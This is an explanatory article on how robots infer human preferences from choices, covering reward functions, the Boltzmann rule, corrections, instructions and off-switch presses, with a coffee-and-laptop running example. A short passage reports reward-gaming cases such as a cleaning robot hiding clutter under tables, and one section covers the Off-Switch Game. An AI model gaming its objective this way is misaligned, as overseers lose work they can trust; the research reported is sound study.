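# How robots infer human preferences from choices among outcomes

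## What does a robot need to know about a person, and why look at choices?

In robotics, preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. The usual method treats an action as a choice among possible outcomes and estimates which preferences would have made that choice likely. Psychologists and economists developed much of the mathematics to study people, and roboticists adopted it later.

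Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table to its owner, and a laptop is in the way. The arm can pass over the laptop, which is quick, or go around it, which takes longer but keeps a spill off the keyboard. Nobody has told the robot how much delay the laptop's safety is worth, and owners differ. Someone with an old machine and a full backup may well prefer the shorter path. Planning software can find either path but has no basis for choosing between them. This scene is a familiar test in current research. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate a seven-jointed arm that carries coffee past a laptop and a person, with an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractions.

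### Trajectories, features and rewards

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that a robot or a person goes through, here one complete way of carrying the cup. When a person chooses among outcomes, the outcomes are usually trajectories. Features are measurable properties of a trajectory. Merker and colleagues use four for the coffee task: distance to the laptop, height above the table, distance to the person, and how upright the cup stays. Two are enough for a worked example, path length in metres and closeness to the laptop, which is scored from 0 (well clear of it) to 1 (directly over it).

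A reward function gives each trajectory a number, higher meaning more preferred. It is the formal stand-in for the person's preferences. In its commonest form it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

R(ξ) = w₁ · length(ξ) + w₂ · closeness(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each feature counts. Suppose each metre subtracts one point, so w₁ = −1. A careful owner has w₂ = −2, and an owner indifferent to the laptop has w₂ = 0.

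| Trajectory | Length (m) | Closeness | Reward, careful owner | Reward, indifferent owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Detour | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The careful owner prefers the detour and the indifferent owner prefers the direct path, each by one point. In this small model, the robot needs to know only w₂ about the person.

Researchers usually model such trajectories with a Markov decision process, the standard description of acting step by step under uncertainty. It consists of states (where the arm and the cup are), actions (how the joints move), transition probabilities, a reward function, and a discount factor. The transition probabilities describe how likely each next state is, given the current state and action; a fast turn, for example, may spill the coffee. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that a reward is multiplied by once for each step of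 delay. It can be left out for a short task of fixed length, like this one. Given the other parts, a planner can compute the best policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state.

The robot does not know w₂ at the start, so it holds a belief, which is a probability distribution over the reward functions the owner might have. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each choice it observes. The new probability of a reward function is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the observed choice under it. Suppose the robot starts at even odds between the careful and the indifferent owner, and models their choices with the Boltzmann rule, in which the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its reward. With the rule's rationality parameter β set to 1, the table above implies that a careful owner would take the detour 73% of the time and an indifferent one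 27%. After one observed detour, the probability that the owner is careful rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and after a second it rises to 0.88.

### Writing the reward by hand

An engineer could set w₂ directly, but that choice may fail in situations the engineer did not have in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She trains a terrain classifier on the ground she expects, which does not include lava. When the robot reaches lava, the classifier returns a meaningless label, the label produces an arbitrary reward, and the robot may drive in. A weight on laptops has the same gap because it does not cover a violin on the same table.

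Their remedy keeps Alice's reward function, but the robot interprets her writing it as evidence of what she wants. Alice tested the robot where there was no lava, so a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same driving, and the robot should treat both as possible. In a grid world modelled on the story, a robot that reasoned this way and planned cautiously avoided the lava, while one that took the written reward literally drove straight through it.

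In practice, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes reward design as a loop: the designer picks some environments, finds weights that work in them, meets a new environment where those weights lead to bad behaviour, adds it to the collection and starts again, possibly after the robot is already in use. Experts also seem to have trouble designing rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth (2023) reports a controlled study in which experts fitted their rewards too closely to one learning algorithm. They also tended to judge each action in each state separately, whereas learning algorithms maximise the total reward. For example, a small bonus for every moment a coffee cup is upright near its owner looks sensible, but it gives a robot more total reward for hovering than for putting the cup down.

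Published work has similar faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to the reward functions in 19 publications on self-driving and found several recurring kinds of bad design. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour across machine learning. In many of them, a system satisfied its stated objective without doing what its designers intended. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter could earn the reward by pushing things under tables. These anecdotes show that the problem occurs in many fields and with modern systems, but they cannot show how often it happens.

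### Copying the motion

Another option, called imitation learning, is to record the owner carrying the cup and have the arm copy the owner's actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, an algorithm uses recorded examples to fit a rule from states to actions, without assuming that the actions served any purpose.

Suppose the laptop always stood in the middle of the table and the owner always went around it on the left. If somebody then moves the laptop to the left, the cloned motion passes over it. Recordings that covered enough laptop positions could have let the cloned rule pick up the pattern. A robot that had inferred w₂ = −2 could plan a new path on the right that the owner never demonstrated. Cloning may also copy incidental movements, such as a wide swing that the owner makes because of a stiff shoulder and not to avoid the laptop.

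Transport researchers make the same distinction about drivers. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of models of route and activity choice, warns that a model that matches observed paths may not have recovered preferences. A learned policy can be good enough to predict traffic on the present network but not the response to a toll or a road closure. Even a reward function that reproduces today's routes may fail to predict that response.

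A driving system that combined imitation with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward) had 38% fewer safety failures than imitation alone, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the economic and machine-learning literature. This is evidence for giving a machine an objective as well as examples, but it does not show that the objective can be inferred from people.

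### Why choices

Few owners could say how many metres a robot should detour to keep a laptop dry, but most could say which of two paths they prefer. Their choices also show their preferences without anyone having to ask. When someone picks one option over another, the robot can lower the probability of every reward function that would have made that choice unlikely.

Many kinds of behaviour fit this description. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) includes demonstrations, answers to comparisons, pushes on the robot's arm and use of the off switch. A person who switches the robot off could have let it carry on, so they presumably preferred a stopped robot to whatever was about to happen. Shoes lined up by a front door are also evidence of a preference, because somebody made the effort to line them up.

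A robot can learn from a person's choices even when their behaviour isn't ideal. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 users and assumed only that a corrected motion was better than the one it replaced. These comparisons were particularly good for inferring the person's goal. Comparisons from the moments before the person stepped in predicted corrections well.

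People teach some things better than others because they can attend to only so much at once. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the variation across a person's demonstrations to detect which features they neglected. If the cup is upright every time, the owner was probably paying attention to that, but if the distance to a bystander varies widely, the owner probably wasn't paying attention to the distance. The robot can then target the neglected feature with a query, which asks the person which of two trajectories they prefer. In the simulations in *Asking Smarter Questions*, starting from this diagnosis beat the standard way of choosing queries by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few.

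### Where the idea came from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed his choice axiom in 1959. It implies that the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the other options available. If an owner takes the detour three times as often as the direct path, adding a third path should not change that ratio. The Boltzmann rule satisfies this axiom. In 1973 the economist Daniel McFadden set out random utility models of choice, in which each option's value has a part the researcher can model and a part the researcher cannot observe. The person takes the best option, but the choices look partly random to the researcher. John Rust extended this in 1987 to dynamic discrete choice, where each decision changes later options and payoffs.

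In engineering, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 when a given linear controller is optimal, which meant inferring the controller's objective from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought this problem into artificial intelligence in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning. They wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to obtain reward functions for building capable agents. They also thought a reward function often described behaviour more compactly than a policy did. In cognitive science, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum argued in 2009 that people understand one another by inverse planning, which means working back from an action to the goal that would explain it.

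The economic and machine-learning lines of research began separately but arrived at nearly the same equations. Rawat and Rust show that the maximum-entropy method Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced for inverse reinforcement learning is almost identical to a standard form of Rust's model. Ziebart's group tried an early version on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing. These lines of research now meet in robotics, because a household robot has to interpret demonstrations, corrections and answers from the same person.

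Economists wanted the mathematics to predict how people would behave under taxes and rules nobody had tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has rarely changed the rate by much, so past data could not show what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and computed how the market would look under other taxes. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions.

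Roboticists and computer scientists wanted rewards they could use to train agents, because reinforcement learning doesn't specify what the reward for wiping a table or scrambling an egg should be. The largest published application of inferring preferences from choices that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

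Any reward function that produces good behaviour is enough for training an agent, but predicting the effect of a new tax requires one that stays right when circumstances change. A kitchen robot can start with the first kind, but it needs the second once somebody rearranges the furniture. *GIFT* (2026), a study of robots in unfamiliar surroundings, distinguishes two ways the robot can then fail. It may have learned a stand-in that merely coincided with the real preference during training, or it may have learned the right preference but apply it unreliably to objects and layouts it has not encountered before.

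A robot faces three problems in inferring a usable reward function from the owner's choice. First, it needs a model of how the owner chooses, because a careful owner will sometimes take the direct path out of haste, and may not have noticed that a detour was possible. Second, it has to consider other preferences the owner might have had, because a detour is evidence of care only if a careless owner would have been less likely to take it. Third, different reward functions can predict exactly the same choices, so some questions will remain open however much the robot observes.

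Another objection applies to the whole approach: preferences capture too little of what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking omits why one option is better and gives poor guidance about new ones. People may also be unable to rank some options. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure life without political freedom may find neither option better, nor the two equal, and a single number per option cannot express that. The same paper answers much of this objection by accepting that a reward function can be a reasonable summary in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are generally willing to trade their values off against each other. Carrying coffee past a laptop looks like such a setting. But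 the summary holds only for that task, and a weight learned from it doesn't show what the same owner would give up for safety when buying a car.

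## How does an observed action become evidence about preferences?

A reward function assigns a number to each trajectory, but much of what people do around a robot is not a trajectory. They push its arm, tell it to keep away from the laptop or switch it off. Before a robot can learn from such behaviour, it has to work out what else the person could have done and which robot motion each option corresponds to. Jeon and colleagues turned this into a general method called reward-rational choice and used it to describe nine kinds of behaviour that researchers had mostly handled with separate techniques.

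The options open to the person form the choice set, C. Sometimes the robot displays them, for example when it plays two animations and asks which is better. Often it has to assume them, because someone who demonstrates one path could have demonstrated many others. The grounding, ψ, is the rule that translates each option into a robot trajectory. A demonstrated path is already a trajectory, but a press of the off switch has to be translated into the motion that follows it, because only the motion has a length and a distance to the laptop.

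The Boltzmann rule then gives the probability of the person's choice under any reward function R:

P(c | R) = exp(β · R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · R(ψ(c′)))

Here c is what the person did, and the sum covers every option c′ in the choice set, including c. If an option stands for several possible trajectories, as an instruction usually does, the robot uses their average reward. One argument for the rule is that it describes someone who settles for options that are good enough on average and whose choices are otherwise as random as possible. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a new belief:

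P(R | c) ∝ P(c | R) · P(R)

### Three routes past the laptop

Suppose the arm has three ways to bring the coffee. Route A is 1 metre long and spends 2 seconds above the laptop. Route B is 2 metres long and Route C is 3 metres long, and neither crosses the laptop. A careful owner's reward is minus the length, minus twice the number of seconds above the laptop. A hurried owner's reward is minus twice the length, whatever is underneath. With β = 1, the rule gives these probabilities:

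| Route | Length (m) | Seconds over laptop | Reward, careful | Probability, careful | Reward, hurried | Probability, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −5 | 0.04 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.71 | −4 | 0.12 |
| C | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0.26 | −6 | 0.02 |

The probability that a careful owner takes Route B is exp(−2) divided by exp(−5) + exp(−2) + exp(−3), or 0.135 / 0.192, which is about 0.71. The probability for the other type of owner is 0.12. If the robot starts at even odds between the two types and the owner takes B, the probability that the owner is careful rises to 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.12), or 86%.

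If the owner had taken Route C, the probability that the owner is careful would have risen to 94%, even though a careful owner likes C less than B. This is because a hurried owner would almost never take C, and the update depends only on how much more likely one kind of owner is than the other to take the observed route.

### When β is very large

As β grows, the rule leaves less and less room for mistakes. In the limit the person always picks the best option, and a choice becomes a set of inequalities:

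R(ψ(c)) ≥ R(ψ(c′)) for every c′ in C

In the coffee example, the reward is −a · length − b · seconds, where a and b are the owner's weights. An owner who takes B and never errs must find it at least as good as A, so 2a ≤ a + 2b, and b is at least half of a. B must also be at least as good as C, so 2a ≤ 3a, and a cannot be negative. Each inequality divides the space of possible weights along a straight line and rules out one side. The first rules out the hurried owner, who has a = 2 and b = 0.

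Many methods use these cuts because they are simple to compute, but they handle mistakes badly. If the same owner takes Route A the next morning because they are late, the robot must also conclude that b is at most half of a. Only weights that make A and B exactly tied fit both choices, and these describe neither kind of owner. A finite β avoids this problem. At β = 5, the hurried-owner hypothesis keeps a probability of about 1 in 22,000 after one choice of B, so later evidence can still raise it. At β = 0, the robot treats choices as random and its belief does not change.

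### Comparisons and demonstrations

The choice set and grounding differ from one kind of behaviour to another.

| Behaviour | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a comparison | The two trajectories on display | That trajectory |
| Demonstrating | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | That trajectory |
| Pushing the arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly by the push |
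| Pressing "off" | Pressing or doing nothing | The motion so far and then standing still, or the whole planned trajectory |
| Giving an instruction | Every instruction the person could have given | All trajectories that fit the words, with equal probability |
| Praising or scolding | Praise or scolding | The robot's trajectory, or the one the person expected |
| Leaving a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | All past human trajectories that end in that state, with equal probability |

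A robot's inference from its owner's choice depends on the option the owner rejected. If the owner picks Route B over Route A, the probability that they are careful rises from 50% to 89%. If they pick B over C, it falls from 50% to 45%, because a hurried owner prefers B, the shorter route, even more strongly than a careful one does. The robot also learns nothing about anything the two options share. If both routes end with the owner getting coffee, the robot can't learn from the choice how much the owner wants it.

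A demonstration indicates that the person prefers it to every alternative, so it usually rules out more reward functions than a single comparison does. However, those alternatives all start where the demonstration started, and the person shows only their favourite. Comparisons can rank any two trajectories, including two poor ones or two with different starting points. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the full set of possible comparisons leaves less ambiguity about the weights than either demonstrations of the best trajectories or corrections. No owner would answer every possible comparison, so the proof shows what comparisons can achieve in principle but not which kind of feedback to collect first.

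Jeon and colleagues examined the order of demonstrations and comparisons in a simulation. They built eight grid worlds of 25 by 25 coloured squares, in which the reward was a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values along a path. The robot could ask for ten pieces of feedback in four of the worlds, each time choosing the request expected to rule out the most weights, and then had to plan in the other four. Across 50 different true rewards, demonstrations gave a lot of information at first and then almost none. Comparisons took longer but kept refining the estimate. A robot that could use both lost less reward than one with demonstrations alone, and needed fewer requests than one with comparisons alone. But the simulated people never made mistakes, and the robot interpreted their behaviour as strict inequalities. Comparisons might become worthwhile sooner with a real person who demonstrates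 clumsily but answers questions reliably.

### The sum over all trajectories

The denominator of the Boltzmann rule has three terms in the coffee example, but far too many to list in a real demonstration. With four possible moves at each step, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 steps, and an arm that moves continuously has even more possible paths.

On a small grid, dynamic programming can compute the sum without listing the paths. Starting at the last step and moving backwards, the robot works out

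V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

for each state s. Q(s, a) is the reward for the current state plus the V of wherever action a leads, averaged if the result is uncertain, and β is taken as 1. V(s) then summarises every path onward from s, so paths that pass through the same square share the work. A 25-by-25 grid with four moves and 20 steps needs about 50,000 small calculations. Ziebart's later maximum causal entropy method works this way.

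Larger problems need approximations. In their simulation, Jeon and colleagues computed the best trajectory for each candidate reward function, added some noisy variants, and used these as the whole choice set. Importance sampling draws trajectories from a convenient distribution and weights each one to correct for how often that distribution produces it. Laplace's method treats the total reward as a smooth hill around one trajectory, which turns the sum into an integral with a known formula. This is quick to compute, but an approximation built around a path on the left of the laptop represents paths on the right poorly.

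Many robots also simplify the calculation by keeping only the most probable weights and discarding the rest of the belief. This makes planning much easier, but the robot no longer has a measure of its uncertainty.

### Pushing the arm

Industrial robots traditionally treat a person's push as a disturbance. The arm gives way for safety and then returns to its original path, so a person who wants it to stay away from a laptop has to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues instead treated the push as evidence that the robot's objective was wrong.

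A push touches the arm at one moment, but the person presumably wants more than a sudden kink in the path. The method therefore spreads the push along the trajectory:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μ A⁻¹ U_H

ξ_R is the robot's planned trajectory and ξ_H the one the person seems to want. U_H holds the push at the moment of contact and zeros elsewhere, μ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix A penalises abrupt acceleration, so that its inverse produces a smooth bulge. Bajcsy and colleagues then applied Laplace's method around ξ_R. Once they also assumed that the weights were probably not far from the robot's starting guess, a simple update remained:

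w_new = w_old + α (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

Φ adds up each feature along a trajectory, and α sets the step size. Suppose the robot starts with the hurried weights, −2 on length and 0 on seconds above the laptop, and sets off along Route A. The owner pushes it towards Route B, which is 1 metre longer and spends 2 fewer seconds above the laptop. With α = 0.5, the weights become −1.5 and −1. Route A is now worth −3.5 and Route B −3, so the robot finishes the delivery on B without a second push.

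Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people who had technical backgrounds. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup but tilted it, lifted it too high or took it over a laptop. Each person tried each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that returned to its original path after being pushed. With the learning robot, people pushed less hard and for less time, and the cup's path came closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the other robot 1.7, but they did not find the learning robot more predictable.

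The study shows that pushes can convey a preference, but its setup made the inference fairly easy. The researchers chose the preference and showed participants the desired path in advance. The robot also had to consider only two features, speed and whichever one the task concerned.

With more features, a push becomes ambiguous because it can change several of them at once. In the worked example, the update weakened the penalty on length from −2 to −1.5, although the owner may dislike long routes as much as ever. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) points out that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture and its distance from the table edge. The paper proposes that the person sometimes move the objects instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is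 acceptable. Every option in this choice set involves the same motion, so length and posture cannot explain the choice.

Ngui and colleagues tested the idea on a laptop with a cup beside it, where only the laptop mattered. When they taught the robot by moving its arm, all four models they compared assigned a high cost to the area around both objects. When they taught it by moving the laptop instead, a model that used hand-written relations between the gripper and each object learned roughly the right area. Two models that had to learn the relations marked too wide an area, and the fourth, an older method, never connected the cost with the laptop. The researchers produced all the examples themselves, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary users would edit a scene as helpfully.

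A correction may also be only partial, because someone who grabs the arm just before it reaches the laptop has little time to find the best path. Wang's comparisons between corrected and original motions allow for this, but the accuracy depends on how the motions are compared. Wang measured the difference between the robot's inferred distribution over goals and the true one, where 0 is a perfect match. With a small neural network, comparing the motions as wholes gave 0.70, while comparing them at 30 matching points gave 0.07. A weighted sum of features gave 1.57 even with the point-by-point comparisons.

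The timing of a correction is also evidence, because the person could have intervened earlier or later. Wang assumed that the person judged the robot's behaviour to be getting steadily worse until they intervened. A model using this assumption predicted the time left before a correction with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for the point-by-point model. Wang did not test whether a robot that acted on these models would need fewer corrections.

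*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) looks more closely at when timing helps. It uses data from the same 120 users, who made 3,585 corrections to an arm that placed blocks in holes. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following fixed paths. For corrections in the first 90% of a motion, combining the timing with the first touch located the intended hole better than either did alone. After the person had let go, timing added nothing, because people usually released the gripper very near the hole. Timing is therefore most useful to a robot designed to help before the person has finished correcting it.

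### Pressing "off"

To learn about a person's preferences when they press its off switch, a robot has to compare the reward of stopping with the reward of carrying on. If it treated the press only as a command to stop, it would stop and then follow the same plan the next morning.

Applying this to the coffee example requires a value for delivering the coffee. That value cancelled out when the robot compared the three routes, because they all deliver the coffee, but a stopped arm delivers nothing. Suppose delivery is worth 3 points to either owner and the arm has travelled half a metre along Route A without reaching the laptop. A careful owner gets −0.5 from stopping the arm and −5 + 3 = −2 from letting it continue, so they press "off" 82% of the time. A hurried owner gets −1 from stopping it and 1 from letting it continue, so they press "off" 12% of the time. One press therefore raises the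 robot's belief that the owner is careful from 50% to 87%, slightly more than a demonstration of Route B does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have reason to leave its off switch working. In the model, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth +2 or −2 to the person. Acting at once and switching off are each worth 0 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 1 on average, because a person who knows what they want will allow the good plan and stop the bad one. This option is better only because the person's decision depends on the plan's value to them, which also makes the decision evidence about their preferences. If lightning switched off the robot instead, the robot would learn nothing about what the person wants.

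Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found limits to this argument. The robot gains less by waiting when it is more certain of the plan's value or when the person is more erratic. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's goal of driving there safely is already clear, and a toddler who presses a big red button probably hasn't found a fault in the driving. How much a robot should learn from being switched off therefore depends on how reliably the person uses the switch.

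### Instructions, praise and scolding

"Don't go over the laptop" is consistent with Route B, with Route C and with never moving at all, so a robot that interprets the words literally could choose any of them. But an owner who wanted the arm to stay still would probably have said so. A robot that includes "stay there" in the choice set can therefore infer that the owner probably wants the arm to move. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning. Jeon and colleagues note that their model of instructions is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of such reasoning.

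An instruction tends to be weaker evidence than a demonstration because it covers several trajectories. Suppose the owner can say either "don't go over the laptop", which covers Routes B and C, or "take any route", which covers all three. The routes covered by the first instruction have an average reward of −2.5 for a careful owner and −5 for a hurried one. For the second, the averages are −3.3 and −4. An owner who gives the first instruction has a 72% probability of being careful, compared with 86% for one who demonstrates Route B.

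Experiments have found that people praise or scold a robot by comparing its behavior with what they expected. The same delivery might get praise on the first day and a complaint a month later, once the owner expects better. A robot that added up praise and scolding as rewards would ignore this change in expectations. In the reward-rational interpretation, scolding means that the person prefers the trajectory they expected to the one the robot took, so the robot also needs a model of what they expected.

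### The state of a room

People also leave evidence behind when no robot is watching. If a fragile vase stands in the middle of a room that someone walks through every day, that person has presumably been avoiding it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, built an algorithm on this idea. The robot sees only the present state of the room, s₀, and adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to it:

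P(s₀ | R) = Σ P(τ | R)

Each τ is a past human trajectory that ends in s₀. The robot looks for the reward function that makes the present state most probable. Jeon and colleagues' version, in the table above, averages the reward of the possible pasts before applying the exponential, so it gives somewhat different probabilities.

Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that effort is evidence about preferences. Keeping a vase intact on a busy route takes effort, so few reward functions would produce an intact vase there. Dust settles on a vase under almost any reward function, so a dusty vase doesn't mean that the owner likes dust.

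Shah and colleagues tried the algorithm in several small grid worlds. They compared it with a robot that followed its written instructions exactly and with two robots that avoided side effects. One of these two penalised any change to the room, and the other penalised changes that made some states harder to reach.

- **Vase:** The robot had instructions only to reach a door. It inferred that it should walk around the vase, as did both of the robots that avoided side effects.
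- **Apples:** The robot had no instructions, but there were apples in a basket near some trees. It inferred that someone wanted apples picked and went on picking them. None of the others did.
- **Batteries:** A toy train was running and one of two batteries had gone. When the instructions did not mention the train, only the robot that inferred preferences replaced the battery to keep it going.
- **Distant vase:** The vase stood far from any route the person was likely to take. The robot broke it, while both of the robots that avoided side effects left it alone.

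How strongly an outcome indicates a person's preferences depends heavily on what the person might otherwise have done. Nobody would walk into a vase far from their path even if they hated it, so its survival is not evidence of care. A dry laptop suggests a careful owner if it sits on a table where people drink coffee every morning, but very little if it sits in a drawer.

The algorithm also needs to know how the world works, because it has to distinguish what people did from what would have happened anyway. Shah and colleagues gave it the rules of each grid world and a list of relevant features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with learned models that simulate human actions backwards in time. Its algorithm reproduced a specific skill from a single snapshot of a simulated body performing it. Homes are harder to learn from because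 their state reflects several people's preferences and their lack of time, so a robot that finds a messy room will not infer that anyone wants it tidy.

### Combining several kinds of behaviour

Because every kind of behaviour produces a likelihood for the same reward functions, a robot can combine them by multiplication:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | R) = P(c₁ | R) × … × P(cₙ | R)

Each term has its own choice set, grounding and β. A careful owner is six times as likely as a hurried one to demonstrate Route B, and nearly seven times as likely to press "off". Together, these actions make the odds that the owner is careful about 41 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

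Jeon and colleagues studied a simulated arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They started with 1,371 possible sets of weights. A reward function that a designer had tuned in two settings ruled out many sets, but some of the rest made the arm behave badly in two new settings. One improved trajectory and one comparison then ruled out every set that gave a wrong path in any of the four settings.

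Combining feedback during physical contact is harder. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) notes that earlier methods either needed prior information about the tasks a person might have in mind or used reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory. Both approaches are awkward when the robot has to respond while someone is holding its arm.

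*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines button presses with the actions people already take as their share of the work. A robot passes ingredients to a person who assembles a pizza. The person may want the cheese on before the sauce, or no more than one ingredient on the worktop at a time. They can press one button to approve of the robot's action and another to disapprove. The robot also treats each of the person's own actions as a choice from the actions available at that moment, and multiplies the likelihoods of all the button presses and actions.

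In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the average error in the inferred weights was 0.15 when the robot used both the buttons and the person's actions, 0.25 with buttons alone and 0.24 with actions alone. The results were much less clear with 21 real participants, who made three pizzas each. The errors were 0.85 with both sources, 1.01 with buttons alone and 0.91 with actions alone, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Candon and colleagues also counted how often the robot's actions would have conflicted with the person's preference. The rate was 36% with both sources and 33% with the person's actions alone, so adding the buttons did not help on this measure. The simulated people chose actions by the Boltzmann rule that the robot assumed, which probably explains part of the gap between the simulated and real results.

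A wrong β also increased the robot's errors in the simulations. The errors were significantly larger when the robot misjudged how reliably people's own actions followed their preferences. Misjudging the reliability of the buttons raised the error less, from 0.10 to 0.12.

Multiplying the odds from several pieces of evidence is valid only if they are independent once the reward function is known. Suppose an owner pushes the arm towards Route B three times in a few seconds, and one push alone gives odds of 6 to 1 in favour of a careful owner. If each push were a separate decision, the odds would be 6 × 6 × 6, or over 200 to 1. If the second and third pushes only finish the first, the robot has seen one decision, and the odds should stay near 6 to 1. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses this problem by interpreting a series of corrections together.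 Earlier methods that learned during a task did not consider how one correction was connected to the next.

### Choosing how to give feedback

Independence also fails when people can choose which kind of feedback to give, a choice that Jeon and colleagues call the meta-choice. An owner who presses "off" when there is no other way to intervene gives the robot different evidence than an owner who presses it when they could have pushed the robot's arm instead.

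In the coffee example, suppose the owner can press "off", push the arm onto Route B or do nothing. For a careful owner, the push is best, with a reward of −2 + 3 = 1 against −0.5 for "off". If the robot puts all three options in one choice set, seeing the owner press "off" raises the probability that the owner is careful from 50% to only 62%, compared with 87% when pushing wasn't an option. Neither type of owner would press "off" very often here, so the robot should also consider a possibility it left out, such as an owner who no longer wants coffee.

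Jeon and colleagues model the decision in two stages. The person first chooses a kind of feedback, based on the rewards they expect from using it, and then chooses a particular push or word. Each stage has its own β, because someone may know that a push is the right response and still push clumsily.

The model was tested in a grid world where a simulated person could correct a robot or switch it off near lava. In one layout, every available correction led through the lava, so the sensible response was to switch the robot off. A robot that considered the person's decision not to correct it became more certain that lava was bad than a robot that considered only being switched off. In another layout, the sensible response was a correction, and the person's decision not to switch the robot off was evidence that reaching the goal mattered. The robot that took into account this choice between kinds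 of feedback, called the meta-choice, planned better in new layouts. Its advantage grew as the simulated people chose their kind of feedback more carefully.

The robot does not normally know how carefully people choose which kind of feedback to give, so Jeon and colleagues also tested it with wrong values for this care, using 50 random reward functions. The exact value made little difference to what the robot inferred if people chose at least moderately well. But its inferences were badly wrong when it assumed people chose deliberately and they actually chose at random. Someone who always uses the off switch because it is the only control they know would mislead such a robot, and Jeon and colleagues recommend dropping the meta-choice for people like this.

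## Do people choose the way the standard model says?

All the updates so far have relied on the Boltzmann rule, so any error in the rule becomes an error in what the robot infers. Two arguments lead to the rule. One assumes that people make mistakes, and the other assumes that they always take the option they like best, but for reasons the robot cannot fully see. Both produce the same probabilities, but they give different explanations for why a careful owner sometimes sends the arm over the laptop.

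### A person who is good enough on average

Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough and do not search for the best one. Jeon and colleagues turn this idea into a condition on averages. The person's average reward falls short of the best available reward by some amount ε:

Σ P(c) · R(c) = max R − ε

Many sets of probabilities meet this condition. To avoid assuming anything else about the person, the modeller picks the set with the greatest entropy, H = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Maximising H under this condition means solving, for every option,

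−ln P(c) − 1 + β · R(c) + κ = 0

where β is the multiplier attached to the condition on average reward, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution is the Boltzmann rule.

Each ε corresponds to exactly one β. The three routes past the laptop were worth −5, −2 and −3 to a careful owner. With β = 1, the owner's choices are worth 0.36 points less than Route B on average. The shortfall is 0.13 with β = 2, and 1.33 with β = 0, when the owner chooses at random. β is negative for an owner who does worse than random.

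Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and the Boltzmann rule are equivalent, but this holds only for their version of satisficing, which constrains the average. Someone who takes the first acceptable route that comes to mind is also satisficing, but their choice depends on the order in which they think of the routes, which the Boltzmann rule does not include. The rule is a cautious guess for a modeller who knows only how large a person's errors are.

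### A person with reasons the robot cannot see

The second argument uses McFadden's random utility model, in which the person always takes the option with the highest total value:

U(c) = R(c) + e(c)

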